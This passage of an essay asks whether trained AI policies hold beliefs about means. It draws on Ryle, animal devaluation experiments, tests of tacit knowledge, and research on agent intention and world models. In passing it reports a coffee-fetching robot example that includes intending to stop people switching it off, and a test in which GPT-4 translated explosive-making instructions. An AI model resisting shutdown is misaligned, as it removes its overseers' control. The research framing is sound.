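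So a stored proposition has to be put to use by something that isn't another stored proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* suggests that Ryle's conclusion was close to this. When he called know-how logically prior to knowledge of facts, he meant that people must be able to act intelligently without consulting recipes or maxims before they can act intelligently by consulting them. The regress shows only that beliefs can't produce skill by themselves. A competent policy can still have beliefs about means, since the planner has both the entries and the code. But because some machinery without beliefs must be there, the next question is how much that machinery could do alone.

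### Being told how to swim

Ryle also argued more directly that no collection of truths could turn a stupid player into a clever one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a swimming lesson. An instructor points to a swimmer and correctly tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes the instructor, and may now know that this is a way for them to swim, but might still drown if thrown into the pool.

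Stanley answers that the pupil has learnt how they "could" swim after some training, but know-how requires knowing how one can swim in one's present physical state. Ephraim Glick (2015) replied with the case of Mary, a good swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, though her body hasn't changed. If she watches a recording of herself swimming the day before, and someone tells her that this is how she can swim right now, she learns exactly the fact that Stanley requires, but she would still drown.

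Intellectualists more often say that the pupil and Mary know the right fact in the wrong way. On this view, someone who knows how to swim thinks of the way to swim under a "practical mode of presentation", which differs from thinking of it as "what that swimmer is doing". Critics find the phrase obscure. John Koethe (2002) suspects that it reintroduces know-how under another name, since it is hard to describe a practical way of thinking about swimming except as the way people who know how to swim think about it.

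A network can be in the pupil's position. Suppose an engineer writes "left, up, right, down, right, right, right leads to G" into part of a network's memory, but none of the network's weights connect that part to its choice of moves. An outsider could read the route there, but the network may still move into the wall.

### Whether a policy is the right kind of program

Pavese (2015) tries to make practical modes of presentation less mysterious by comparing them with computer programs. The comparison draws on Gottlob Frege's idea that a phrase has a sense as well as a referent. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but present it in different ways. Pavese suggests that a program determines an output somewhat as a sense determines a referent. A program is also practical, because it breaks a task down into the smallest operations the system can execute and ways of combining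 them. A system that represents a task this way can do each part and combine the parts, so it can do the task. The swimming pupil has no such breakdown of the task. This partly answers Koethe's worry, because the account assumes only small abilities.

The planner's seven-move list fits the model very well. Each item is an operation the agent can execute, and the agent combines them in the order listed. The table also fits, though a little awkwardly. Its seventeen rows are instructions the agent can execute, such as "at A without the key, go left", but they don't specify a sequence. The sequence comes from the grid, because going left puts the agent in a new situation, and it then looks up the row for that situation.

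The trained network is harder to fit into the model. It runs a program, but the program's basic operations are multiplications and additions, and the task it breaks down is turning a picture into a move. The program doesn't include the task of getting to G. Whether the network also represents that task as a series of parts, such as getting the key and then going through the door, depends on how training has shaped its activations. We can't infer this from the fact that the network runs on a computer.

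A further difficulty is that a program is only part of what an intellectualist needs. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposition known by a person with know-how combines a practical way of thinking about a method with the thought that the method is a way to do the task. The table has at most the practical part. Nothing in it marks the seventeen rows as a way to reach G, and they would be the same if an engineer had written them to bring the agent to that square for some other purpose. The planner does have something like the second part, because it keeps a list of moves only after checking that the last move ends on its target.

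A goal-conditioned policy falls in between. Thirteen tables, each labelled with a goal, connect each goal with a procedure for reaching it, and the label is a little like the thought "this is a way to G". But the label only selects a table. The system can't use it to infer, for example, that another agent with a key could also reach G. A policy may therefore have the practical part of what intellectualists call know-how without the part that would make that know-how a belief about means.

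Ryle took the fact that people learn skills gradually as another sign that know-how isn't knowledge of facts. Somebody can half know how to play the piano, but nobody can half know that Ithaca is in New York State. Networks also learn gradually, and one that is halfway through training may reach G from only nine of the seventeen situations. Pavese replies that people can know part of the answer to any question. For example, one person may know more than another about who came to a party. If know-how is knowledge of an answer with many parts, a learner can pick up the parts one by one, so gradual learning is compatible with either view.

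### What H.M. learnt at the mirror

A well-known case in psychology seems to show that a person can gain a skill without gaining knowledge of facts. Surgeons treated a man known as H.M. for severe epilepsy by removing the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain, and afterwards he couldn't form new memories of facts or events. Brenda Milner (1962) had him trace the outline of a five-pointed star while he could see his hand and the star only in a mirror. This is difficult at first because the mirror reverses some of the movements. H.M. improved over ten trials and over three days, although on each day he had no memory of having seen the task before.

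Many cognitive scientists concluded that the brain stores facts in a declarative system and skills in a separate procedural system. Several philosophers have used this to argue against intellectualism. If the procedural system holds all of a person's know-how for movement, and the declarative system holds all of their knowledge of facts, then some know-how involves no knowledge of facts.

Stanley and Krakauer point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the task. He forgot them afterwards, but he remembered them while drawing, and without them he wouldn't have known what to do with the pencil. In a later study by Shumita Roy and Norman Park (2010), patients with amnesia learnt to use unfamiliar tools whose purpose they couldn't work out by looking. They improved from day to day, but only because somebody explained the tools to them again every day. A person who needed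 that explanation before each session would hardly count as skilled with the tools.

On this account, the patients did keep "motor acuity", meaning their movements became smoother and less variable with practice. Stanley and Krakauer compare this with getting better at judging the angle of a line. They accept that acuity may not involve knowledge of facts, but hold that a skill consists of both acuity and a growing stock of knowledge about which action to choose. They also deny that a person must be able to put such knowledge into words. A punch-drunk boxer still has this knowledge even if all he can say is "this is how you fight a southpaw" while swinging his fists.

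The reply shows that H.M.'s skill depended partly on knowledge of facts. But he improved from one session to the next, and he remembered no facts that could explain the improvement. Something in his nervous system had adjusted to the mirror, and that adjustment improved his tracing without being a belief about how to trace a star.

A trained policy is less like H.M. than it seems, even though training improves it in a similar way and somebody else tells it the goal each time. The grid requires no acuity, because a move to the left is always exactly one square. A network trained there can only be learning which move to choose, and Stanley and Krakauer think people need knowledge for that part of skill. But their claim is about people, and the table chooses correctly in every situation without any knowledge of facts about the grid.

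The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that human experts are more like the table. On his view, people follow rules as beginners and stop using them as they become experts, much as a child stops using training wheels. He and Stuart Dreyfus described the expert as "discriminating thousands of special cases". Stanley and Krakauer object that a tennis champion would then relate to tennis as H.M. did to mirror drawing. A player who switches from a groundstroke to a drop shot because of where the opponent is standing seems to be using knowledge of the game.

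Stanley and Krakauer also take from Aristotle the idea that being able to make mistakes on purpose is a mark of skill. A doctor can use the same knowledge to cause illness or restore health, and an archer who knows how to hit the target can use that knowledge to miss it narrowly. The table can't make mistakes on purpose. An engineer who wanted it to stop one square short of G would have to write new rows, while the planner would need only a new target.

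### Players who are wrong about their own eyes

In research that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, players watching a ball come through the air shifted their gaze one or more times to a point ahead of it. These anticipatory eye movements are part of how they catch the ball, but the players don't believe they make them. They think they are following the ball the whole time.

This looks like know-how without a belief about means, or even with a false one. Intellectualists can reply that a person with a false belief about how they catch a ball may also have a true one. A player could wrongly believe "I keep my eyes on the ball throughout" and also believe, of the way they actually use their eyes, that it tends to work. Whether the players have that second belief depends on what a belief is. If believing something requires being willing to acknowledge it, they don't.

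The belief is much easier to have on Robert Stalnaker's functional account, where believing something is being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Suppose Athena intentionally catches the ball in game after game, always by the same method. She is then disposed to take the steps that make up the method, and taking them satisfies her desire to catch the ball, or is likely enough to. So she believes that the method is a way for her to catch the ball, whatever she says about her eyes. Stalnaker (2012) sees no reason why belief or knowledge must be expressible in speech, since asserting something is one of many actions that knowledge can guide.

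On this account, having a belief requires little more than succeeding reliably. The table is disposed to make the seven moves, and making them takes it to G. If the table "wants" to reach G, then by the same reasoning it believes that the seven moves are a way to get there. A researcher who trained a probe on a network's activations to look for such a belief would have nothing further to find, because the success that prompted the search would already have established the belief, and a failed search couldn't count against it.

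The account may require somewhat more for belief than that. Athena's catching is intentional, and without that condition the argument would imply that Susie, who annoys Joe by tapping on her cigarette packet, believes that tapping annoys him. The definition also refers to satisfying one's desires "whatever they are", so somebody who believes that a method is a way to catch the ball should also be disposed to avoid it when they want to drop the ball. On this stricter reading the table doesn't qualify, because it has one set of moves and no second desire to serve. It is less clear whether the ball players qualify, because a player who wanted to drop the ball would probably just open their hands, and their eyes might go on jumping ahead as before.

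### Getting the queen out early

If beliefs are so easy to attribute, an attribution can be useful even when nothing inside the system matches it. Dennett's example in *Brainstorms* (1978) is a designer who said that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was a good prediction, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but according to Dennett none came close to meaning "I should get my queen out early". The tendency came from many processes that were doing other things. Cummins's version is a different program that has the same tendency but stores an instruction to bring out the queen.

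Rodney Brooks built robots that took the idea further. *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) describes a mobile robot with several layers of control, each of which connected its sensors to its motors fairly directly. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things. The next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places it could detect. The robot had no central model of its surroundings and no component that made plans. Brooks thought it was better for a robot to use the world as its own model, by looking again whenever it needed to know something.

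An agent in this style could handle the grid with three rules if its sensors picked up the direction of the key, the door and the goal. It would step towards the key until it had it, then towards the door while in the left room, and towards the goal from the door onwards. These rules work in all 108 layouts, whereas a table needs 1,836 rows to cover them. So a system can compress the problem a great deal, and cope with changed surroundings, without containing anything like a plan.

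This success has limits. The rules work because the next useful thing is always within sensor range and nothing in the room blocks the way to it. If the key were out of range, the agent would need some memory of where it had been. In a maze, the rule "step towards the key" would leave it stuck in a corner. Brooks's robots also had modest goals.

People say that ants know how to carry food back to their nest, and the ants' behaviour is goal-directed. Some intellectualists reply that the state behind this behaviour need not be the same kind as the state behind human know-how. Human skill also differs in other ways, for instance in how far people can revise what they do in the light of reasons. This seems right, but anyone who says it can no longer infer from competent behaviour that the agent has a belief about means.

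### One cause behind many performances

Stalnaker's account requires so little for belief that examining the network can't add anything. Requiring a sentence-like item that means "the key is a way to G" is probably too strict, since even an explicit program can do without one. Gareth Evans and Martin Davies developed a test of intermediate strictness while asking what it means to say that speakers tacitly know the rules of their language.

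Evans (1981) imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learnt each sentence separately, as a tourist learns phrases from a book, while another might have learnt what each of the twenty words means. Both understand the same sentences, so their behaviour doesn't distinguish them. Evans proposed that the second speaker has, for each word, a single state that helps to explain how they understand all ten sentences containing it. The difference would show in how the speakers learn and forget. If an injury destroyed the second speaker's state for one name, they would lose ten sentences at once, while the first speaker could lose any one of those sentences and keep the other nine.

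Davies turned this into a general test. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if one internal state is a common cause of the many performances that fit the rule. The system doesn't have to represent the rule explicitly, let alone be able to state it.

The grid's 108 layouts contain 540 situations, five per layout, in which the agent doesn't yet have the key, and the right move in each takes it closer to the key. In the large table, a separate row produces each of these moves, so someone could corrupt one row and leave the other 539 as they were. In the agent with three rules, the same rule produces all 540 moves, so removing it would stop the agent from fetching the key anywhere. The test therefore separates two systems that make identical moves, and it also separates the two chess programs. In the program Cummins imagined, a single instruction causes the early queen moves in every game.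 The early queen moves of Dennett's program have no such common cause, or at least none that is about the queen, so the program wouldn't tacitly know the rule, however well the designer's remark predicts its play.

Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can, because certain features of their architecture satisfy Davies's three conditions. The first, semantic description, requires roughly that we can describe the system's inputs and outputs as having meaning. The second, causal systematicity, requires the same internal state or process to be at work wherever the same pattern in meaning occurs. The third, syntactic structure, requires the inputs, in the form in which the system processes them, to share some property that triggers this state or process each time. Budding's thesis, *What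 do language models know when they know language*, describes tacit knowledge in this sense as a particular causal and explanatory structure inside a system.

One of Budding's examples is the claim that a language model knows that Paris is the capital of France. A model could correctly answer a hundred differently worded questions about this by learning a hundred separate associations, or one state could be involved in all of the answers. We couldn't tell which from the answers alone. In a talk, *Investigating LLMs internal processing through tacit knowledge*, Budding calls the evidence for tacit knowledge in language models preliminary.

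The common-cause test is valuable for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, because it defines what to look for and what would count as not finding it. The researcher picks a family of performances that a single piece of knowledge would explain, and looks for a state that contributes to all of them. The network passes if changing that state changes the whole family together and leaves unrelated behaviour alone. It fails if each performance depends on something different, even if it never makes a mistake. The state can be spread over thousands of activations, and it needn't resemble a sentence. A probe might locate a candidate, but the researcher also has to intervene on it, because the test is about causes. In an interview with Cursor, *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, Budding says that it is difficult to design an intervention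 whose effect is due to the intended change, and that one could write a dissertation on that alone.

Even a network that passes the common-cause test may not have a belief. Evans thought that tacit knowledge falls short of belief, because a belief can serve many different projects. A rat that has been sick after eating a certain food will avoid it, and that is about all it can do with what it has learnt. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can also keep it away from the children, or serve it to an enemy. The agent with three rules is like the rat. It passes the test for the rule "without the key, go to the key", but it can use that rule only to fetch keys.

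A planner whose model includes the general fact that locked doors open only for an agent with a key would be more like the person. All 540 moves also depend on that fact, and if someone changed it so that doors opened for everybody, the planner would stop making detours for the key in every layout. But if the planner's goal were to keep a second agent out of the right-hand room, it could use the same fact to work out that it should reach the key first.

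## Behavioural experiments that change the goal or the link between action and goal

A rat that avoids a food because it was once sick and a person who believes the food is poisonous behave alike until their situation changes. To tell such cases apart, psychologists change the situation and watch what the animal does. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defended a standard they had proposed five years earlier. Under this standard, an animal's action deserves an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it comes from a belief that the action causes a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome, working together rationally.

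There is a test for each of the two states. In outcome devaluation, experimenters make the goal less wanted and check whether the action that led to it stops without new training. In contingency change, they alter whether the action leads to its outcome and check whether behaviour changes to match. An animal that presses a lever because it wants food and believes that pressing brings food should press less when it wants food less or when pressing no longer brings food.

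### Rats that went off their pellets

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food. The rats also received a second food regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the method, in which the rats ate sucrose pellets and were then injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill.

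Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it now produced nothing. In both experiments, rats pressed less if they had come to dislike the food earned with the lever than if they had come to dislike the free food.

The lever no longer delivered pellets, so the rats couldn't have learnt by trial and error that pressing now led to something nasty. The control rats had also been ill, so sluggishness from illness can't explain why the first group pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

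The rats had learnt that pressing the lever brought pellets, and later that the pellets were nasty. They combined these facts even though they had never pressed the lever and then tasted a nasty pellet. The machine that annoys Joe couldn't do this, because it stores only an average reward for each option. If Joe's groans stopped being rewarding, it would keep smoking until enough unrewarded cigarettes had lowered the average.

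### Free food and a pigeon that can't wait

In a typical contingency experiment, as *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes it, an animal first learns to press a lever for a pellet, and then the same pellets start to arrive whether or not it presses. The animal presses less. Psychologists measure the link between an action A and an outcome O as

$$\Delta P = P(O \mid A) - P(O \mid \text{not } A),$$

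the chance of the outcome with the action minus its chance without. If pressing brings a pellet 60 per cent of the time and not pressing never does, ΔP is 0.6. If pellets also come 60 per cent of the time without pressing, ΔP is 0 and there is no reason to press.

Free food also fills an animal up, which could by itself make it press less. To control for this, the experimenters in *Controlling one's world* taught marmosets two actions that each earned a different juice. They then compared sessions in which the free juice was the one the action earned, which made the action pointless, with sessions in which it was a different juice and the action still had a purpose.

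A stricter version makes the action prevent the outcome. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learnt that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and so pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pigeon pecked on every trial, got nothing, and gradually stopped. Once it stopped, the food came back, so the stimulus signalled food again and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

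Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected that an animal can fail such a test and still have a belief. Some chicks in a similar experiment still got food about 30 per cent of the time, and perhaps that was enough to sustain a belief that approaching the bowl brings food. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon's cycle is the opposite of what such a belief would produce. A creature that believes pecking brings food should peck more after a peck has been followed by food, but the pigeon resumed pecking because it had got food when it didn't peck. That food had restored the stimulus as a signal for food, and the signal triggered the pecking.

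They add that evolution has fitted animals to their natural surroundings, so an animal's behaviour there will look rational whether or not beliefs produce it. To test for beliefs, an experimenter has to create a situation in which the usual links between action and goal fail. A trained policy's behaviour will likewise look rational in the situations it met in training, with or without beliefs.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

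An animal may fail a devaluation test because the experimenter didn't change the desire. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that worked for sugar solution while hungry and were then made thirsty. The switch changed their behaviour only if they had previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. The rats apparently had to learn from experience what the solution was worth to them when thirsty, and an experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that they were working out of habit.

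The experiment by Balleine and colleagues is closer to the key-and-door grid, because one action is useful only as a step to another. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, for example pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The reward was water at first, then sugar solution in one last session. Half the rats got an injection of lithium chloride straight after that session, which put them off the sugar. The other half got it six hours later, too late to have that effect.

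The next day, with nothing to drink, the rats that had been ill straight away did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In a follow-up experiment, all the rats had the injection straight after the session, and some then tasted the sugar again before the test. Those rats did less of the first action, but the extra taste made no difference to the second.

This result would be odd if a single chain of means-end beliefs controlled both actions, since a rat with no use for the sugar has no use for either action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that two processes are at work. Actions close to the reward depend on cues that signal it, as the pigeon's pecking did, and earlier actions depend on what the animal has learnt from experience about how good the reward is. The quick drop in the second action may therefore be the weaker evidence of a belief about means,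 even though it looks like the rational response. In the grid, a devaluation test could likewise give different results for the last few steps to the goal and for the trip to the key.

Even when an animal clearly passes such a test, several mechanisms could explain its behaviour. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* presents a model of the brain in which seeing the lever activates a representation of the food. This activation is stronger when the animal is hungry than when it is full, and it biases the choice of action. The model explains why a full rat presses less, and it includes a representation of the outcome, but it doesn't require the rat to consider pressing and predict what would happen.

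### Do people stop caring about outcomes with practice?

Adams (1982) found that rats which had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less once the food lost its value, while rats which had made 500 kept pressing as before. Many psychologists concluded that practice gradually shifts control from a goal-directed system to a habit system, in which the sight of the lever triggers the press directly. If this were true of skilled agents in general, the most practised policies would be the least likely to act on beliefs about which actions achieve their goals.

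In people, however, the effect has been hard to find. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports finding only one published demonstration, by Tricomi and colleagues (2009). Participants in that study pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they wanted no more. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those trained for one day.

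de Wit and colleagues report five failures to find anything similar. In their first experiment, 74 students learnt to press a left or right foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist on that side. Some had two training trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes in front of the participant. Avoidance responses fell by 74 per cent on average for the disconnected side and by 2 per cent for the other, and the drop didn't depend reliably on the amount of training. A second experiment used unpleasant noises and up to 96 trials per signal, with much the same result. A task with coins as rewards and two attempts to repeat the 2009 study didn't find the effect either.

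Two other teams later failed to reproduce the 2009 result. Most of their participants hadn't adjusted their pressing at all, even after only one day of training, and the teams suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that further training adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it during the test and could keep what they earned for later. Some may have pressed because they were bored.

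The new experiment used money, so that pressing for the devalued outcome cost the participants money. Across 107 participants, training again made no difference, and most people adjusted. The people who carried on tended to be those for whom the devaluation hadn't worked, in some cases because they had misunderstood the instructions. The reanalysis of the two earlier teams' data found the same connection. These extra analyses weren't planned, but they fit the warning about thirsty rats. An agent that carries on may have a goal that the experimenter overlooked, so carrying on doesn't prove that it is ignoring its goal.

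Changing the contingency hasn't produced the missing habits either. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, ran three three-day experiments. In the first, 50 students saw shapes on a screen and could press a key to earn coins. They had 24 two-minute blocks of practice with one shape and six with another. During practice, pressing paid off 60 per cent of the time and waiting never did. In the test, pressing paid off as often as before but waiting paid off 90 per cent of the time, so ΔP (the probability of a payoff after pressing minus the probability after waiting) went from 0.6 to −0.3. Presses per second fell from 0.90 to 0.38 for the heavily practised shape and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other.

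These results don't show that people lack habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which the same people respond habitually when they have to answer very fast but correctly when they have more time. One agent can apparently have both a habit and the knowledge that overrides it, and which one guides its behaviour depends on the test.

Knowledge can also fail to control behaviour. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, people with the disorder understood the link between actions and outcomes as well as healthy participants did, but they responded more than the healthy participants when the link was weak. An observer who saw only their key presses would have concluded that they didn't understand the link.

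### The same tests on a network

These tests are easier to run on a trained network than on a rat in one respect, because an engineer can freeze the weights to prevent the network from learning through weight changes during the test. But the network also needs a way to detect that its goal has lost its value, as a rat can by tasting the pellets. If the grid network was trained only to reach G and has no input for a goal, it can't detect this and will keep going to G. That behaviour doesn't show that it lacks a belief that the key is a way to G. With a goal-conditioned policy, the experimenter can specify another square as the goal, but the thirteen tables from earlier would also pass that test.

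Contingency changes, which alter the link between action and goal, apply more naturally to AI agents than changes to the goal do. An experimenter could leave the door unlocked and see whether the agent still goes to the corner for the key, which it no longer needs. A language-model agent that fetched a useless key seems to have failed a test of roughly this kind.

Neuroscientists use a more elaborate test, the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011 to separate model-based from model-free choice. Suppose an agent first chooses left or right. Left leads to a red room 70 per cent of the time and a blue room 30 per cent, and right does the reverse. In each room the agent makes a second choice, which may bring a reward, and the chances of reward drift slowly over many trials.

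The informative trials are those with an unusual transition. Suppose the agent goes left, happens to land in the blue room, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to go left, because that choice came before the reward. A planner works out that the blue room is now worth visiting and that going right is the better way to get there, so it becomes more likely to go right. Human participants behaved like a mixture of the two.

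In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and colleagues (2018) used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent neural network on many episodes of a version of this task. The network received its last action and reward as inputs, and its activations carried information from one step to the next. After the researchers froze its weights, the network still adapted within each new episode to where the rewards were, using only its changing activations. Its choices after unusual transitions looked like the planner's.

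This was an early and influential sign that model-free training can produce behaviour that looks model-based. But Akam, Costa and Dayan had already raised a difficulty in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015). They showed in simulations that a model-free agent can produce the planner's pattern if its inputs include what happened on the previous trial. In the example with two rooms, such a habit needs only four rules:

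| Last trial | Next first choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in the red room | Left |
| No reward in the red room | Right |
| Reward in the blue room | Right |
| No reward in the blue room | Left |

An agent that goes left, lands in the blue room and gets a reward will now go right, as the planner does. The rules also match the planner's tendency in the other cases, but none of them includes the fact that right usually leads to the blue room. Trial and error could establish all four rules as long as one room tends to stay better than the other for a while, because going right would then usually succeed after a reward in the blue room.

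Swapping the transitions, so that going right usually leads to the red room, would expose this habit. After a reward in the blue room, an agent with the habit would still go right, while a planner would stop doing so as soon as it noticed the swap. But a recurrent network trained on many such swaps might have learnt a longer set of rules that covers them too. An experimenter can always add another change, but each one only makes a memorised response less likely and doesn't rule it out.

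### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another way to find out what an agent is trying to achieve is to ask whether it would still have reason to act if the outcome were guaranteed without that action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) turns this idea into a definition of intention. Suppose an agent's action brings about an outcome, and some other action were certain to bring it about too. If the agent would then do at least as well by choosing the other action, it intended the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

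In symbols, an agent following policy π has a reason to bring about a set of outcomes Y if there is some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi \mid W}}\Big].$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if, in the circumstances W, the outcomes Y were what they would have been under π. The definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would be enough. This excludes side effects and allows for people with several reasons. For example, a donor might give to charity to help others, impress friends and save tax, but not give for any one of these reasons alone.

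Suppose that reaching G in the grid is worth 1 and each move subtracts 0.1. Fetching the key first takes seven moves and scores 0.3. Walking right three times without the key scores −0.3, because the agent only bumps into the door. If the agent were guaranteed to have the key anyway, those three moves would take it to G and score 0.7. Walking right would then score at least as well as fetching the key, so by the definition an agent that fetches the key intends to get it. The definition therefore covers means as well as final goals. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee and, in doing so, intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off first.

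These calculations use the agent's own model of what causes what. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model, so an intention under this definition involves something like a means-end belief. But nobody can simply read this model off a trained network, so they also offer a behavioural definition, under which an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when an experimenter fixes that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent responds optimally to every possible change and switches policies only when it gains from doing so.

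They apply the behavioural version to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of one agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end, so it wasn't going there just to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course for a nearby coin. Both agents collect the coin every time in the ordinary game, so their performance there doesn't show this difference.

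Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. When the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first and, once the user had said that, towards "banana".

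In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. This kind of test can give misleading results because telling a language model that an outcome is guaranteed also gives it new text to react to, and the experimenter can't easily change one without the other.

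The grid shows a further problem, which is that the behavioural version can credit a table with an intention. The table of seventeen rows has a row for being at A with the key, because the agent passes through A on its way back from the corner, and the move in that row is "right". If an experimenter hands the agent the key at the start, the agent will skip the corner and go straight to the door. Strictly, its move has changed but its policy hasn't. But Ward and colleagues count a different reply to a different prompt as a change of policy for GPT-4, and by that standard the table intends to get the key. They accept that the behavioural version may credit a very broad range of systems with intentions, and say that it suits systems better the more closely they resemble rational agents. The table isn't a rational agent, since it would still send the agent to fetch the key if the door were unlocked.

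### Taxi routes and detours

Such changes can also show how narrow a policy's competence is. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. Given a start and a destination, the best models produced legal turns and reached the destination nearly 100 per cent of the time.

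The researchers then forced detours by occasionally replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. When they did this at about 1 per cent of turns, the success rate fell to roughly two-thirds. At that rate, about 67 per cent of 40-turn journeys would have no detour, so a model that failed after every detour would do about as well. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others.

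A detour changes only the car's position. Each turn still leads where it always did, so this isn't quite a contingency change. A driver with a map in mind would plan a new route from the new position, and so would the planner in the grid. The failure is therefore good evidence that the model's near-perfect navigation didn't come from a correct map of the city. It's weaker evidence about means-end beliefs in general, because the model might have had accurate beliefs about the journeys it knew and none about the rest.

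In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked what foundation models carry over to new tasks. They trained models further on a small amount of data from a new task, where the right answers depended on some underlying state, and checked whether the models generalised as a system that tracked that state would. One transformer had learnt to predict the orbits of planets accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the laws that best fitted them differed from one set of solar systems to another. In the board game Othello, models tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same next moves.

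This tests something close to Evans's requirement that a belief be able to serve many different projects. The orbit model's information was good enough for one project but of little use for the next. But a poor result could also occur because the further training failed to use something the network contains.

A policy that passes a wide range of these tests is sensitive to the link between its actions and its goal, at least for the changes the experimenters tried, so it is more likely to stop doing something that no longer works. But the planner and the four-rule habit can make the same choice after the same unusual transition, even though only the planner has worked out where that choice leads. To tell them apart by behaviour, an experimenter has to test a change that the habit's training didn't cover, and may not know which changes those are without looking inside the system.

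## Theorems on what a competent policy must contain

A theorem can cover a whole class of goals and every policy that is good enough at them, whatever its design, while an experimenter can only try a few changes to the goal or the surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove such a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent is reliably good at a wide range of multi-step goals, anyone who can see what it would choose can work out, to within a known error, what follows from each action in each situation. The researchers conclude that even a model-free agent of this kind must have learnt a world model, whereas Brooks thought that robots could manage without one.

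### The agents and goals that the theorem covers

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. For each state $s$ and action $a$, there is a fixed probability, $P_{ss'}(a)$, that the next state will be $s'$. A world model here is a list of estimates of these transition probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in, and every state must be reachable from every other.

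The grid with the key and the door fails this last condition because the agent can never put the key down and so can't return to a situation without it. The grid would meet the condition if the first move after reaching G always returned the agent to A and the key to its corner.

A goal is made of sub-goals. Each sub-goal requires certain states or actions to occur now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, and a goal can allow several alternative sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so "get the key, then get to G" has depth 2.

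The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that never chooses at random, and a failure rate, $\delta$, measures its competence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance any policy could have. If the best possible policy would get the machine repaired or reported 60 per cent of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ must do so at least 30 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was trained or whether its preferences are consistent.

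### How choices reveal the odds

The proof works by offering the agent two options and seeing which it takes, much as one could learn what a good gambler thinks of a horse by offering both sides of a bet.

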